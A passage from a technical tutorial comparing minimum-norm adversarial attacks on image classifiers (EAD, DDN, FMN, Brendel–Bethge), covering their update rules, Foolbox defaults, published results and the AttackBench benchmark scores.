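minimise ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c · h(x + δ).

Setting β to 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner objective. A positive β favours perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged. Chen and colleagues first tried the tanh substitution, but the results barely changed with β. They replaced the substitution with a shrinkage step. After each gradient step, the attack resets every pixel that differs from the original by at most β to its original value and moves the others back towards theirs by β. The search over c stays the same.

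On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.001, this lowered the mean L1 distance from 13.6 to 8.2 but raised the mean L2 distance from 0.39 to 0.50. On ImageNet, the L2 distance more than doubled. Foolbox's default β is 0.01, which on MNIST raised the mean L2 distance from 1.95 to 2.40. EAD's default settings therefore suit L1 estimates, and the Carlini–Wagner attack is better for L2.

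## DDN, FMN and Brendel–Bethge: attacks that stay near the boundary

DDN, FMN and the Brendel–Bethge attack need no outer search in Foolbox, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack restarts for every value of its weight c and projected gradient descent restarts for every budget. DDN and FMN change the allowed length of the perturbation after every gradient step, depending on whether the model currently gives the wrong label, so they repeatedly cross the decision boundary at shorter distances from the original image. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original image.

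### DDN: a new radius at every step

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) wanted an attack fast enough to use while training a network. The Carlini–Wagner attack was too slow, mainly because each image needs its own c. They found that the best values of c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

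DDN has no such weight. It keeps a perturbation δ and a radius ε, and each step has three parts. With g as the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, the attack first moves a distance α along the gradient:

u = δ + α g/‖g‖₂.

It then changes the radius:

ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the current point is misclassified, and ε ← (1 + γ)ε if it is not.

Finally it gives the perturbation exactly this length and clips the pixels to their valid range:

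δ ← clip(x₀ + ε u/‖u‖₂, 0, 1) − x₀.

DDN returns the closest misclassified point it found during the run. Projected gradient descent shortens a perturbation that is too long but leaves a shorter one unchanged, whereas DDN also lengthens short ones. The gradient therefore affects only the perturbation's direction and the predicted label affects only its length, which is why the attack is called decoupled direction and norm.

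In the two-pixel example with the curved boundary, the smallest adversarial perturbation has length 0.690. Suppose DDN has already found the best direction, and the radius ε starts at 1 with γ = 0.05. The attack succeeds at 1, 0.95, 0.903, 0.857, 0.815, 0.774, 0.735 and 0.698. It fails at the next radius, 0.663, so the radius grows to 0.697, where the attack succeeds again.

From then on, failures and successes alternate. One decrease and one increase together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful radius is 0.25% smaller than the one before, falling from 0.697 to 0.695, 0.693, 0.691 and 0.690. Once the direction has converged, DDN can therefore get within about 0.25% of the minimum, even though each step changes the radius by 5%.

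A real run starts at the original image, which the model classifies correctly, so the first update raises the radius to 1.05. The direction also has to converge, but this makes almost no difference in this example, and DDN finds a perturbation of length 0.697 on the ninth step.

Rony and colleagues chose γ = 0.05 to suit a run of 100 steps. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one brightness level in one colour channel of one pixel, which has an L2 length of 1/255 ≈ 0.004. A change to a single channel value rounds to one level or to nothing if it is below 1.5/255 ≈ 0.006. A radius that starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% at every step can just about reach the smallest perturbation in 100 steps, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

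Foolbox also defaults to a starting radius of 1, γ = 0.05 and 100 steps, but the default in Foolbox 3.0.2 was only ten steps. With ten steps, the radius for a correctly classified image rises to 1.05 and can then fall at most nine times, to 0.66. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where the typical distance is about 0.13, that default would make nearly every estimate about five times too large. Readers of DDN results from an early release of version 3 should check whether the user raised the number of steps.

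Even with 100 steps, the attack needs about 42 to reach a radius of 0.13. In the paper, the step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve and stays above 0.13 until about step 77. So for most of the run, each step is longer than the perturbation itself, and the new direction comes mostly from the latest gradient. Only the last 20 or so steps make fine adjustments.

### DDN's original results

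Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the Carlini–Wagner attack and Foolbox's DeepFool on three undefended networks: the MNIST and CIFAR-10 designs that Carlini and Wagner used, and Inception-v3 for ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset. They did not include projected gradient descent as an attack. The table gives median L2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets.

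| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 9 × 10,000 steps | 1.41 (54,007) | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.398 (21,309) |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps with one c | 1.64 (100) | 0.162 (91) | 0.959 (48) |
| DeepFool | 2.29 (98) | 0.150 (25) | 0.266 (41) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.45 (100) | 0.133 (100) | 0.323 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.43 (1,000) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.319 (1,000) |

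With 100 steps, DDN came within 3% of the full Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. On the 1,000 ImageNet images, Carlini–Wagner took over 35 hours and DDN took about ten minutes. Running DDN for ten times as long reduced the median perturbation size by only about 1%, so 100 steps seem to be enough on ordinary networks.

With only 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack did worse than DDN on all three datasets, even though the researchers had tuned its settings for each dataset and kept DDN's fixed. The gap was wider when the attacks had to produce the hardest wrong label for each image. On MNIST, the 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack with a single value of c succeeded on only 32% of the digits in this setting, while DDN succeeded on all of them. On ImageNet, 1,000 steps of DDN reached the hardest of 100 random labels at a mean distance of 1.22, compared with the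 2.22 that Carlini and Wagner had reported.

DeepFool found a smaller median distance than DDN on ImageNet, which is surprising for such a simple attack. Rounding may explain it. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 brightness levels at every step, and they mention this only for DDN. Any entry that DDN changed had to move by at least 1/255, so at a distance of 0.319 it can have changed at most about 6,600 entries, or 2.5% of the roughly 268,000 in an Inception-v3 input. An attack that can spread smaller changes over the whole image can more easily find a small perturbation. But DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, and its mean distance over the successes was 0.380, slightly higher than the 0.362 of DDN with 1,000 steps.

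The researchers then trained networks using 100-step DDN. They ran the attack on each training image, capped the length of the perturbation, and trained the network to label the perturbed image correctly. To compare these networks with those of Madry's team, they attacked both with DDN, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner and kept the shortest perturbation found for each image. On MNIST with a budget of 1.5, the DDN-trained network kept 87.2% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for Madry's. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, the figures were 67.6% and 56.1%.

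The comparison is a little unfair to Madry's networks, because his team had not trained them against L2 perturbations. The 67.3% accuracy for his MNIST network at a budget of 1.5 is also too high. Schott and colleagues had already measured a median distance of 1.4 for that network with the Boundary Attack, so its accuracy at 1.5 must be below 50%. All three attacks in the DDN paper start from the original image and follow gradients, and combining them lowered the median distance only from DDN's 1.90 to 1.83.

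### FMN: starting from an estimated distance

Pintor and colleagues built FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, on the same idea. DDN rescales every perturbation to length ε, which works well for L2 but badly for other norms, particularly those that favour changing few pixels. FMN shortens a perturbation only if it is longer than ε, as projected gradient descent does. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the margin m.

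The margin lets FMN estimate its first radius instead of taking it from the user. Until the attack has found a misclassified point, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖₂ + m(x₀ + δ)/‖∇m(x₀ + δ)‖₂.

The second term is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary. After the first success, FMN changes ε by a percentage, as DDN does. If the current point is misclassified, FMN lowers ε by a fraction γ and caps it at the smallest adversarial distance found so far. If the point is correctly classified again, FMN raises ε by the same fraction. It then takes a gradient step of length α, projects the result onto the ball of radius ε, and clips the pixels.

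Both γ and α shrink during the run. For a run of K steps,

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

which starts near γ₀, falls fastest halfway through, and flattens out near γ_K. The radius therefore swings widely at first and settles down later. DDN's radius keeps changing by 5% until the last step.

In the two-pixel example, FMN's first estimate is 0.894, the same as DeepFool's result. With Foolbox's default settings, the radius then falls to 0.850, 0.807, 0.767, 0.729 and 0.693, and the attack succeeds each time. It fails at 0.659 and succeeds again at 0.691. FMN is within 0.5% of the minimum after six gradients. Unlike DeepFool, it keeps looking for a closer point after its first success.

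FMN's initial estimate saves the most time when the smallest perturbation is tiny. DDN needs about 42 steps to shrink its radius from 1 to 0.13, while FMN starts near the right value if the margin is roughly linear. But a bad first estimate is harder to correct. Because γ shrinks, 100 steps of percentage cuts can reduce ε by a factor of only about 13, compared with almost 170 for DDN. If the margin is nearly flat around the original image, dividing the margin by its tiny gradient gives a huge estimate, and FMN may run out of steps before it reaches the nearest boundary point.

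FMN can also start from an image that the model misclassifies. It then runs a ten-step binary search between that image and the original to find a point near the boundary, and uses the remaining steps to improve that point. Such a starting image is optional for FMN but required for the Brendel–Bethge attack.

### Brendel–Bethge: following the boundary

Brendel and colleagues took the idea from their earlier Boundary Attack, but the new attack chooses its steps with gradients instead of at random.

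It starts from any misclassified image, however far away. A binary search of at most ten steps along the straight line to the original image finds a point close to the boundary. From there, the attack repeatedly estimates the boundary as a flat surface and looks for the best step d along it. With xₖ as the current point and b = ∇m(xₖ), it solves

minimise ‖xₖ + d − x₀‖₂ over d, subject to b · d = −m(xₖ), ‖d‖₂ ≤ r and xₖ + d ∈ [0, 1]^N.

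Each step minimises the distance from the original image under three conditions. The first puts the new point on the estimated boundary. The second limits the step to a trust region, a ball of radius r within which the flat estimate should be reasonably accurate. The third keeps the pixels valid. The researchers wrote a special solver for this problem, so solving it adds little to the running time.

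In Brendel's (2019) code, *BrendelBethge attacks*, the L2 step combines a move straight to the estimated boundary, which is flat, with a move along it towards the original image x₀. If the two together are longer than the trust-region radius r, the code keeps the first move and shortens the second. If neither the trust region nor the pixel limits restrict the step, it ends at the point on the estimated boundary nearest to x₀. SuperDeepFool uses the same projection, but only after DeepFool has crossed the boundary.

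In the two-pixel example, x₀ is again (0, 0). Suppose the attack starts from the white image, (1, 1), which the model misclassifies. The binary search finds the boundary at (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.707 from x₀. The gradient of the score there is (1, 1.5), so the estimated boundary is the line x₁ + 1.5x₂ = 1.25. The nearest point to x₀ on this line is (0.385, 0.577), at a distance of 0.693. A second step reaches (0.357, 0.590), at a distance of 0.690. The attack gets almost exactly to the minimum with two gradients because it solves directly for the nearest point on the estimated boundary, and the true boundary is nearly flat there.

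The implementation adds two precautions. It moves only 90% of the way back to the estimated boundary from a misclassified point, and 110% of the way from a correctly classified one. It also averages each new estimate of b with earlier ones, which get a weight of 0.8, to smooth out gradient noise.

Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable at the boundary, where the label changes, which is a good argument for working there. Close to the original image x₀, a confident model's output may hardly change, so its gradient can be a poor guide. An attack that starts at x₀ has to cross this flat area first.

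### Why the starting point matters

On a smooth boundary with one nearest point, where the attack starts makes little difference. If the attack in the two-pixel example begins at (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), its first step leads to (0.8, 0.4), and it takes three steps instead of two to reach 0.690.

The starting point matters more when there are several wrong classes. For example, a linear model might give the true class a logit of 0 and two wrong classes, A and B, logits of x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.8. From the original image at (0, 0), the boundary with class A is 0.5 away and the boundary with class B is 0.8 away. If Brendel–Bethge starts from (0.1, 1), which the model assigns to class B, the binary search stops at (0.08, 0.8) and the next step leads to (0, 0.8). No small move along the boundary brings the point closer to the original image, so the attack stays there and its distance estimate is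 60% too large. FMN and DeepFool start from the original image and move to class A instead.

Brendel and colleagues reduced this risk in their experiments by starting from the nearest image in the dataset that the model put in a different class. Such an image probably belongs to a class whose boundary is close. Running the attack from several starting images and keeping the smallest perturbation also helps.

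The Brendel–Bethge attack cannot run without a misclassified starting image. Brendel's code draws random noise images until the model misclassifies one, though according to a message in the code, starting from the result of the fast gradient sign method or DeepFool might work better. Foolbox also uses noise by default. According to *brendel bethge attack*, a set of examples for using the attack, the noise search sometimes finds no misclassified image, and the attack then fails. This could be one reason Foolbox's version succeeded on only 38% of images in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues.

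*brendel bethge attack* addresses this with DatasetAttack, a Foolbox class that picks starting points from ordinary images. The user feeds it several batches of images and passes it to the Brendel–Bethge attack. If the attack has to produce a particular wrong label, the user may need to supply many batches, because at least one image must have that label.

If the Brendel–Bethge attack fails on many inputs, the user should first check whether it had a valid starting point for each one, because the gradient part never starts without it.

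### Foolbox's defaults compared

The settings below come from Foolbox's current documentation.

| | DDN | FMN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| First radius | 1 | estimated | none |
| Change of radius per step | 5% | 5%, falling to 0.1% | none |
| Misclassified starting image | not used | optional | required |
| Binary search towards the original | none | 10 steps, if given a starting image | 10 steps |

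In Foolbox, FMN's first gradient step has length 1 by default. Pintor and colleagues ran 1,000 steps and tried first steps of 1, 5 and 10, so Foolbox's default is much lighter than the attack they tested. Foolbox added FMN after version 3.0.2. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, the original FMN code ranked among the top five L2 attacks, but Foolbox's version did not.

The documentation lists the Brendel–Bethge settings without explaining them. In Brendel's code, the trust region's radius r is the learning rate times the number of entries times the pixel range. If Foolbox uses the same formula, its default rate of 0.001 gives r ≈ 3.1 for a CIFAR-10 image, several times the typical distance on the networks in these papers. The trust region would then hardly restrict the first steps. The names of two other settings suggest that Foolbox halves the rate 20 times during the run, which would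 make the last steps tiny.

### Brendel–Bethge's original results

Brendel and colleagues measured L2 distances on the same six networks as in their comparison with projected gradient descent, which used a different norm. They again ran each attack five times. They tried up to 96 combinations of settings for Carlini–Wagner and kept the best result for each of 1,000 images. The table gives median L2 distances when any wrong label counts as a success.

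| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry's network | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, Kolter and Wong's provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry's network | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

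Brendel–Bethge was never worse than the other attacks, but the differences on the distilled network and Madry's CIFAR-10 network are too small to matter. Its advantage was clearest on the two hardened MNIST networks. On Madry's MNIST network, Carlini–Wagner's result was almost three times as large as Brendel–Bethge's. The pattern was similar when the attacks had to reach a chosen wrong label, with median L2 perturbations on Madry's MNIST network of 1.70 for Brendel–Bethge, 2.22 for DDN and 4.79 for Carlini–Wagner.

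On ImageNet, DDN did clearly worse than Carlini–Wagner in this comparison, although it had done better in its own paper. The two papers used different networks and tuned Carlini–Wagner differently. Rony and colleagues ran the long version with its published settings, while Brendel and colleagues searched for better ones.

The Brendel–Bethge attack generally came close to its final L2 result after 10 to 20 queries, each giving a prediction and a gradient, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred. It was also less sensitive to its settings. Making the trust region a hundred times too large or too small worsened its results by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold error in the learning rate worsened Carlini–Wagner's by almost 50%. Trying one setting instead of eight made Brendel–Bethge's results only 4% worse, but using one setting and one repetition made them 15 to 19% worse. This suggests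 that repeating the attack often finds a closer boundary point than a single run does.

### FMN's original results

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with attacks from five years of earlier work on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images for each dataset. Every attack got at least 1,000 predictions per run. They tuned the settings in two ways, first by choosing one configuration for the whole dataset, and second by running each attack 10 to 16 times on every image and keeping the best result. The table gives the median L2 distance with one configuration, and in brackets the median with the best run for each image.

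| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.63 (1.49) | 1.47 (1.46) | 1.75 (1.43) | 1.61 (1.41) |
| MNIST, Madry's | 5.15 (4.22) | 2.01 (1.71) | 1.82 (1.34) | 1.42 (1.23) |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 3.71 (2.78) | 2.62 (2.56) | 3.02 (2.61) | 2.61 (2.50) |
| MNIST, certified defence | no value | 1.15 (0.79) | 4.57 (1.61) | 1.56 (0.94) |
| CIFAR-10, Madry's | 0.86 (0.67) | 0.66 (0.64) | 0.86 (0.63) | 0.67 (0.61) |
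| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues' | 1.00 (0.74) | 0.77 (0.73) | 0.95 (0.70) | 0.74 (0.69) |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 0.99 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.91) | 1.10 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.91) |

With the best run for each image, FMN had the smallest or joint-smallest median on every network except the one with a certified defence, where DDN did better. With one configuration, FMN and DDN were about equal, as each was ahead on three networks and they tied on the remaining one. The paper claims only comparable performance for L2, which seems right, and FMN's larger gains were for other norms.

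Brendel–Bethge looks much weaker here than in its own paper, at least with one configuration. Excluding the certified network, its medians were 16 to 37% higher than with the best run for each image, while DDN's were at most 18% higher. The starting points probably account for part of this. Pintor and colleagues started the attack from a random image of another class, while Brendel and colleagues used the nearest one. *PDPGD* (2021) also describes the attack's results as sub-optimal. It introduced a competing attack that updates both the perturbation and the weight between size and misclassification at every step, so it also avoids Carlini–Wagner's outer search. Foolbox does not include this attack.

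Pintor and colleagues also counted how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 queries. On five of the seven networks, DDN and FMN needed fewer than 30. On Madry's MNIST network, DDN needed 136 and FMN 94, and on the certified MNIST network, DDN needed 474 and FMN 190. Foolbox's default of 100 steps is therefore too low for some hardened networks, where 1,000 steps are worth using.

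The three attacks take similar time per query. On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, a query took 24.1 milliseconds with DDN, 24.9 with FMN and 26.6 with Brendel–Bethge. FAB, which computes gradients for every class, took 84.3 milliseconds.

Of the three original papers, only the FMN paper compares its attack with projected gradient descent in L2. Pintor and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 queries each, after tuning them on 20 other images. At an L2 budget of 0.15, projected gradient descent fooled a ResNet-18 on 61.7% of the images and a VGG network on 61.4%, while FMN fooled them on 65.8% and 66.2%. This is a strong result for FMN, because projected gradient descent could use all its queries on that one budget while FMN was searching for the smallest perturbation. The table gives only success rates, so it does not show how much larger the perturbations from projected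 gradient descent would have been.

At a budget of 0.5, FMN also lowered the estimated robust accuracy of the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network from 66.4% in the best previous evaluation to 65.5%, though the FMN figure comes from a subset of the test images.

### One network in three papers

All three papers report results for Madry's MNIST network, so their medians can be set side by side. The test images may differ slightly.

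| Attack | Rony and colleagues | Brendel and colleagues | Pintor and colleagues, one configuration | Pintor and colleagues, best run per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.11 | 3.24 | 5.15 | 4.22 |
| DDN | 1.90 | 1.59 | 2.01 | 1.71 |
| Brendel–Bethge | not run | 1.15 | 1.82 | 1.34 |
| FMN | not run | not run | 1.42 | 1.23 |

The Carlini–Wagner results vary by a factor of 2.4, and the number of steps is the most likely reason. Rony and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps for each of nine values of c, while Pintor and colleagues allowed 250. Brendel and colleagues allowed 1,000 and got a result in between. The short runs allow a fair comparison at equal compute, but they are weak evidence of how small a perturbation Carlini–Wagner can find with more steps.

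DDN and Brendel–Bethge vary less, by factors of about 1.3 and 1.6. But DDN's estimate of 1.90 in its own paper is about 65% above the 1.15 that Brendel–Bethge later found. DDN had run for 1,000 steps, and on the ordinary networks it had nearly stopped improving well before that. On a network like this one, an estimate can still be far too high even when more steps no longer lower it.

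## AttackBench: the same attacks under one query budget

Papers report very different distances for the same attack on the same network, largely because their authors run it for different numbers of steps. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove that difference. They first posted it in 2024 and published it at the AAAI conference in April 2025. AttackBench runs every attack on the same images and networks with the same limit on computation, then scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest perturbations that any attack in the benchmark found.

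The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations. Some implementations come from the attacks' inventors and the rest from six libraries: Foolbox, Adversarial Library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Torchattacks, DeepRobust and CleverHans. Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks against five CIFAR-10 networks, using the whole test set, and four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images.

### How the benchmark runs an attack

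AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. A typical iterative attack gets about 1,000 steps, because each step uses one forward pass to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the input gradient. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks need several passes per step. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, for example, Adversarial Library's version of FAB used 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes.

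A wrapper around the network enforces the limit by counting the passes for each image. It also records the closest adversarial image found so far. Once an image has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct label for every prediction and zeros for every gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. Recording the closest image also corrects a common weakness, because some implementations return their last perturbation even when an earlier one was smaller.

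Cinà and colleagues changed only the number of steps in each attack, to fit the query limit, and left the rest of the code and settings alone. DDN ran for about 1,000 steps in the benchmark. Foolbox by default runs DDN for 100 steps and L2 projected gradient descent for 50, so its defaults may not give similar results.

Fixed-budget attacks also need a search for the smallest budget that works. For L2, the search starts at ε = 1, halves ε after a success and doubles it after a failure. Once one budget has worked and another has failed, it switches to binary search. The search normally has ten rounds, which leaves about 100 steps for each. If an attack needs a budget of 0.1, it succeeds at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and fails at 0.0625. The five remaining rounds narrow the interval to about 0.002, or 2% of the distance. Foolbox 2 had a similar search with 20 rounds of ten steps. AttackBench's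 search finds the budget less precisely, but its longer runs make false failures less likely.

### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an attack by the area under its curve of robust accuracy against the budget. An image x counts as correctly classified at every budget below its distance d_x, so for n images the area up to a limit ε₀ is

A = (1/n) · Σ min(d_x, ε₀).

The area is therefore the average distance, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. If the network's ordinary accuracy is a₀, an attack that never succeeds has an area of a₀ε₀. The smallest area, A*, comes from taking the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. The optimality score places the attack between these two extremes:

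optimality = (a₀ε₀ − A) / (a₀ε₀ − A*).

An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. Scionis and colleagues use the same score and set ε₀ to the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero.

Suppose the network misclassifies one of four images from the start. The best known distances are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so ε₀ = 0.9, and an attack finds 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. Then a₀ε₀ = 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, A* = 0.375 and A = 0.4, because the 1.5 counts as only 0.9. The attack scores 0.275/0.3, or about 92%. It falls short of 100% only because of the second image. The larger error on the fourth image doesn't lower the score, because that image's best known distance is already ε₀.

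On a given network, the gap between an attack's score and 100% is proportional to the average excess length of its perturbations, again with the cap at ε₀. An attack that scores 90% therefore has five times the average excess of one that scores 98%. Scores from different networks can't be compared this way because their denominators differ.

The reference distances are the smallest that this set of attacks found, so they may be larger than the true minimum. If every attack misses the nearest boundary point of an image, the miss doesn't lower any attack's score. Adding a stronger attack later would lower A*, which would lower the other attacks' scores.

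### Foolbox's attacks on five networks

The five CIFAR-10 networks differ widely in their defenses and in their accuracy on unperturbed images. The first is an undefended Wide ResNet with 94.8% accuracy. The second was trained on attacked images, including many generated by a diffusion model, and has 92.4%. The third was trained to be less confident on attacked images (confidence calibration) and has 89.9%. The fourth was trained for provable robustness and has only 39.0%. The fifth is a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and has 65.5%.

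The table gives the L2 optimality scores of Foolbox's implementations in percent. The last column gives the average total number of forward and backward passes per image on the undefended network.

| Attack | Undefended | Generated data | Calibrated | Provable | k-winners | Mean | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 92.9 | 2,000 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 97.4 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 88.3 | 1,990 |
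| Projected gradient descent | 93.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 60.6 | 70.6 | 79.7 | 1,990 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 78.6 | 1,560 |
| FMN | 66.2 | 48.0 | 62.4 | 34.8 | 57.9 | 53.9 | 1,876 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 57.6 | 0.9 | 40.6 | 161 |
| Fast gradient method | 45.5 | 35.9 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 60 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 26.5 | 4.3 | 78.5 | 40.9 | 4.3 | 30.9 | 634 |

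DDN came first on all five networks and the Basic Iterative Method came second. The Basic Iterative Method did well for such a simple attack, helped by a budget search and about 100 steps per round. On ImageNet, DDN again led the L2 ranking across all libraries, followed by targeted APGD (98.1%), the Basic Iterative Method, FMN and ordinary APGD (95.9%). Foolbox does not include APGD.

Projected gradient descent did worse than the Basic Iterative Method everywhere, although the two attacks are nearly the same. This is probably because Foolbox's defaults give projected gradient descent a random start and steps an eighth as long. Short steps are a disadvantage on real networks, where the gradient keeps changing direction.

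The query limit puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage. Foolbox's defaults allow it up to 90,000 gradients per image, but here it could use only about 1,000. Its scores show how it compares with the other attacks under the same query budget, and it could probably find smaller perturbations in a longer run.

### One step against many

Foolbox's fast gradient method fooled the undefended network on 98.6% of the images (including those the network already misclassified), but its perturbations were too long. Its score is 54.5 points below 100%, compared with 2.0 for DDN and 2.6 for the Basic Iterative Method, so its average excess length is about 27 times DDN's and 21 times the Basic Iterative Method's.

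It also used only 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, compared with about 1,000 of each for the two iterative attacks. The gap in running time was smaller, with DDN taking about eight times as long.

The single-step attack's 20 backward passes suggest a search of 20 rounds instead of ten, and they all compute the same gradient at the original image. Each round tries a different length along that one direction. If the line crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.3, three rounds find an interval from 0.25 to 0.5, and 17 more narrow it to a width of about two millionths. The length is then practically exact for that direction, so more rounds would not improve the result.

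Only a gradient computed at a new point can correct the direction. In the two-pixel example with the curved boundary, the uncorrected direction made the perturbation about 14% too long. A random start would let the single-step attack try other directions, but each would still depend on one gradient.

Recomputing the gradient does not guarantee a better result. DeepFool clearly beat the fast gradient method on the undefended network and ran faster. The two scored almost the same on the calibrated network, but on the k-winners-take-all network DeepFool scored 0.9%, compared with 38.6% for the fast gradient method. DeepFool uses the step length given by its linear estimate and stops at the first wrong label, whereas the benchmark searches for a good step length for the fast gradient method.

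### FMN and Brendel–Bethge

Two of the low scores in the table probably come from problems in Foolbox's code or default setup, because those two attacks did much better elsewhere.

The FMN authors' own implementation scored 97.6% on the undefended network, compared with 66.2% for Foolbox's. On the network trained with generated data, the scores were 96.4% and 48.0%. Adversarial Library's version scored close to the authors' on both networks. Foolbox's version fooled the undefended network on every image, but the perturbations it found were not small.

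For the L1 and L-infinity norms, Foolbox's FMN matched the original code almost exactly, so the fault must be specific to L2, such as in that part of the code or its settings. Cinà and colleagues do not identify the cause. Until it is found, DDN or another library's FMN are better options for Foolbox users who want L2 distances.

The Brendel–Bethge attack hardly ran on four of the five networks. Its pass counts show that it rarely got the misclassified starting image it needs.

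| Network | Wrong before the attack | Wrong after the attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.2% | 5.4% | 634 | 0 |
| Generated data | 7.6% | 8.6% | 646 | 2 |
| Calibrated | 10.1% | 81.6% | 571 | 178 |
| Provable | 61.0% | 61.1% | 637 | 0 |
| k-winners | 34.5% | 34.6% | 630 | 0 |

On the four networks where the attack failed, nearly all the images counted as successes were ones the network already misclassified. The attack used hundreds of predictions per image and almost no gradients, which suggests that its default search through noise images failed. Batching may have made this worse. The benchmark processes CIFAR-10 images in groups of 128. If one image without a starting point stops the whole group, then even a 5% chance of failure per image would let only about one group in 700 run. On the calibrated network, where the attack did start, it scored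 78.5%. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the boundary-following stage works when the user supplies good starting images.

The printed scores of failed runs are also unreliable. Brendel–Bethge changed the label of only about 0.2% of the images on the undefended network, so the formula should give it a score close to zero, but the printed score is 26.5%. Torchattacks' version of APGD made one prediction per image and computed no gradients, yet its printed score is 66.2%. Foolbox's FMN has the same score as this APGD run on two networks, 66.2% on the undefended one and 62.4% on the calibrated one. That could be a coincidence, but it makes the exact size of FMN's shortfall uncertain. It is safer to check the success rate and the number of passes before interpreting a low score.

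### The same attack in different libraries

Foolbox's DeepFool shows that a rewritten attack can closely match the original. It had the same score as the original code on the undefended, calibrated and generated-data networks, and the scores differed by less than half a point on the other two.

Other attacks vary much more between libraries. The Basic Iterative Method scored 97.4% in Foolbox and 34.2% in ART on the undefended network, and 95.0% and 0.7% on the calibrated network. Projected gradient descent ranged from 51.4% in DeepRobust to 96.1% in ART on the undefended network, so no library is best for every attack.

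*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the benchmark, reports an even larger drop for APGD, from an average of 90.9% in Adversarial Library to 26% in ART. The per-network results suggest that the ART figure is for the L1 norm. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. It also reports that some attacks crash because of errors in initialisation or label handling, and that some cannot use a different budget for each image.

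Torchattacks' APGD stopped after one prediction when the benchmark ran it in batches. In a separate L-infinity test with one image at a time, it matched the original code at 98.5%, so a user who tried it on a single image would not have noticed the problem.

DDN offers a cleaner comparison because Adversarial Library has two versions of it. One is labelled NQ, presumably for "no quantisation", meaning that it does not round pixels to 256 brightness levels. The NQ version scored 98.0% on both the undefended and the calibrated network, while the ordinary version scored 93.3% and 82.4% respectively. Foolbox's version scored within 0.1 points of the NQ version on every network, so it apparently does not round either.

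These scores support the suspicion that rounding held DDN back in its original ImageNet test, where DeepFool found a smaller median distance. Rounding hurts most when the best perturbations are tiny. On the hardened network trained with generated data, where the best perturbations are larger, rounding lowered DDN's score by only 0.3 points. Users who need adversarial images to survive being saved as 8-bit files still have to round them, and should then measure the distance again.

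### Strong attacks that Foolbox lacks

In *AttackBenchLib*, a Python package for running the benchmark, Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues list which attacks each library contains. Foolbox lacks APGD, ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD. Adversarial Library has all four, but users have to install it from GitHub. The table shows L2 results for some attacks missing from Foolbox and for the authors' version of FMN.

| Attack and source | Undefended | Generated data | Calibrated | Provable | k-winners | Mean |
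|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, authors' code | 97.9 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 81.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| APGD, targeted, authors' code | 98.9 | 97.5 | 92.0 | 78.6 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
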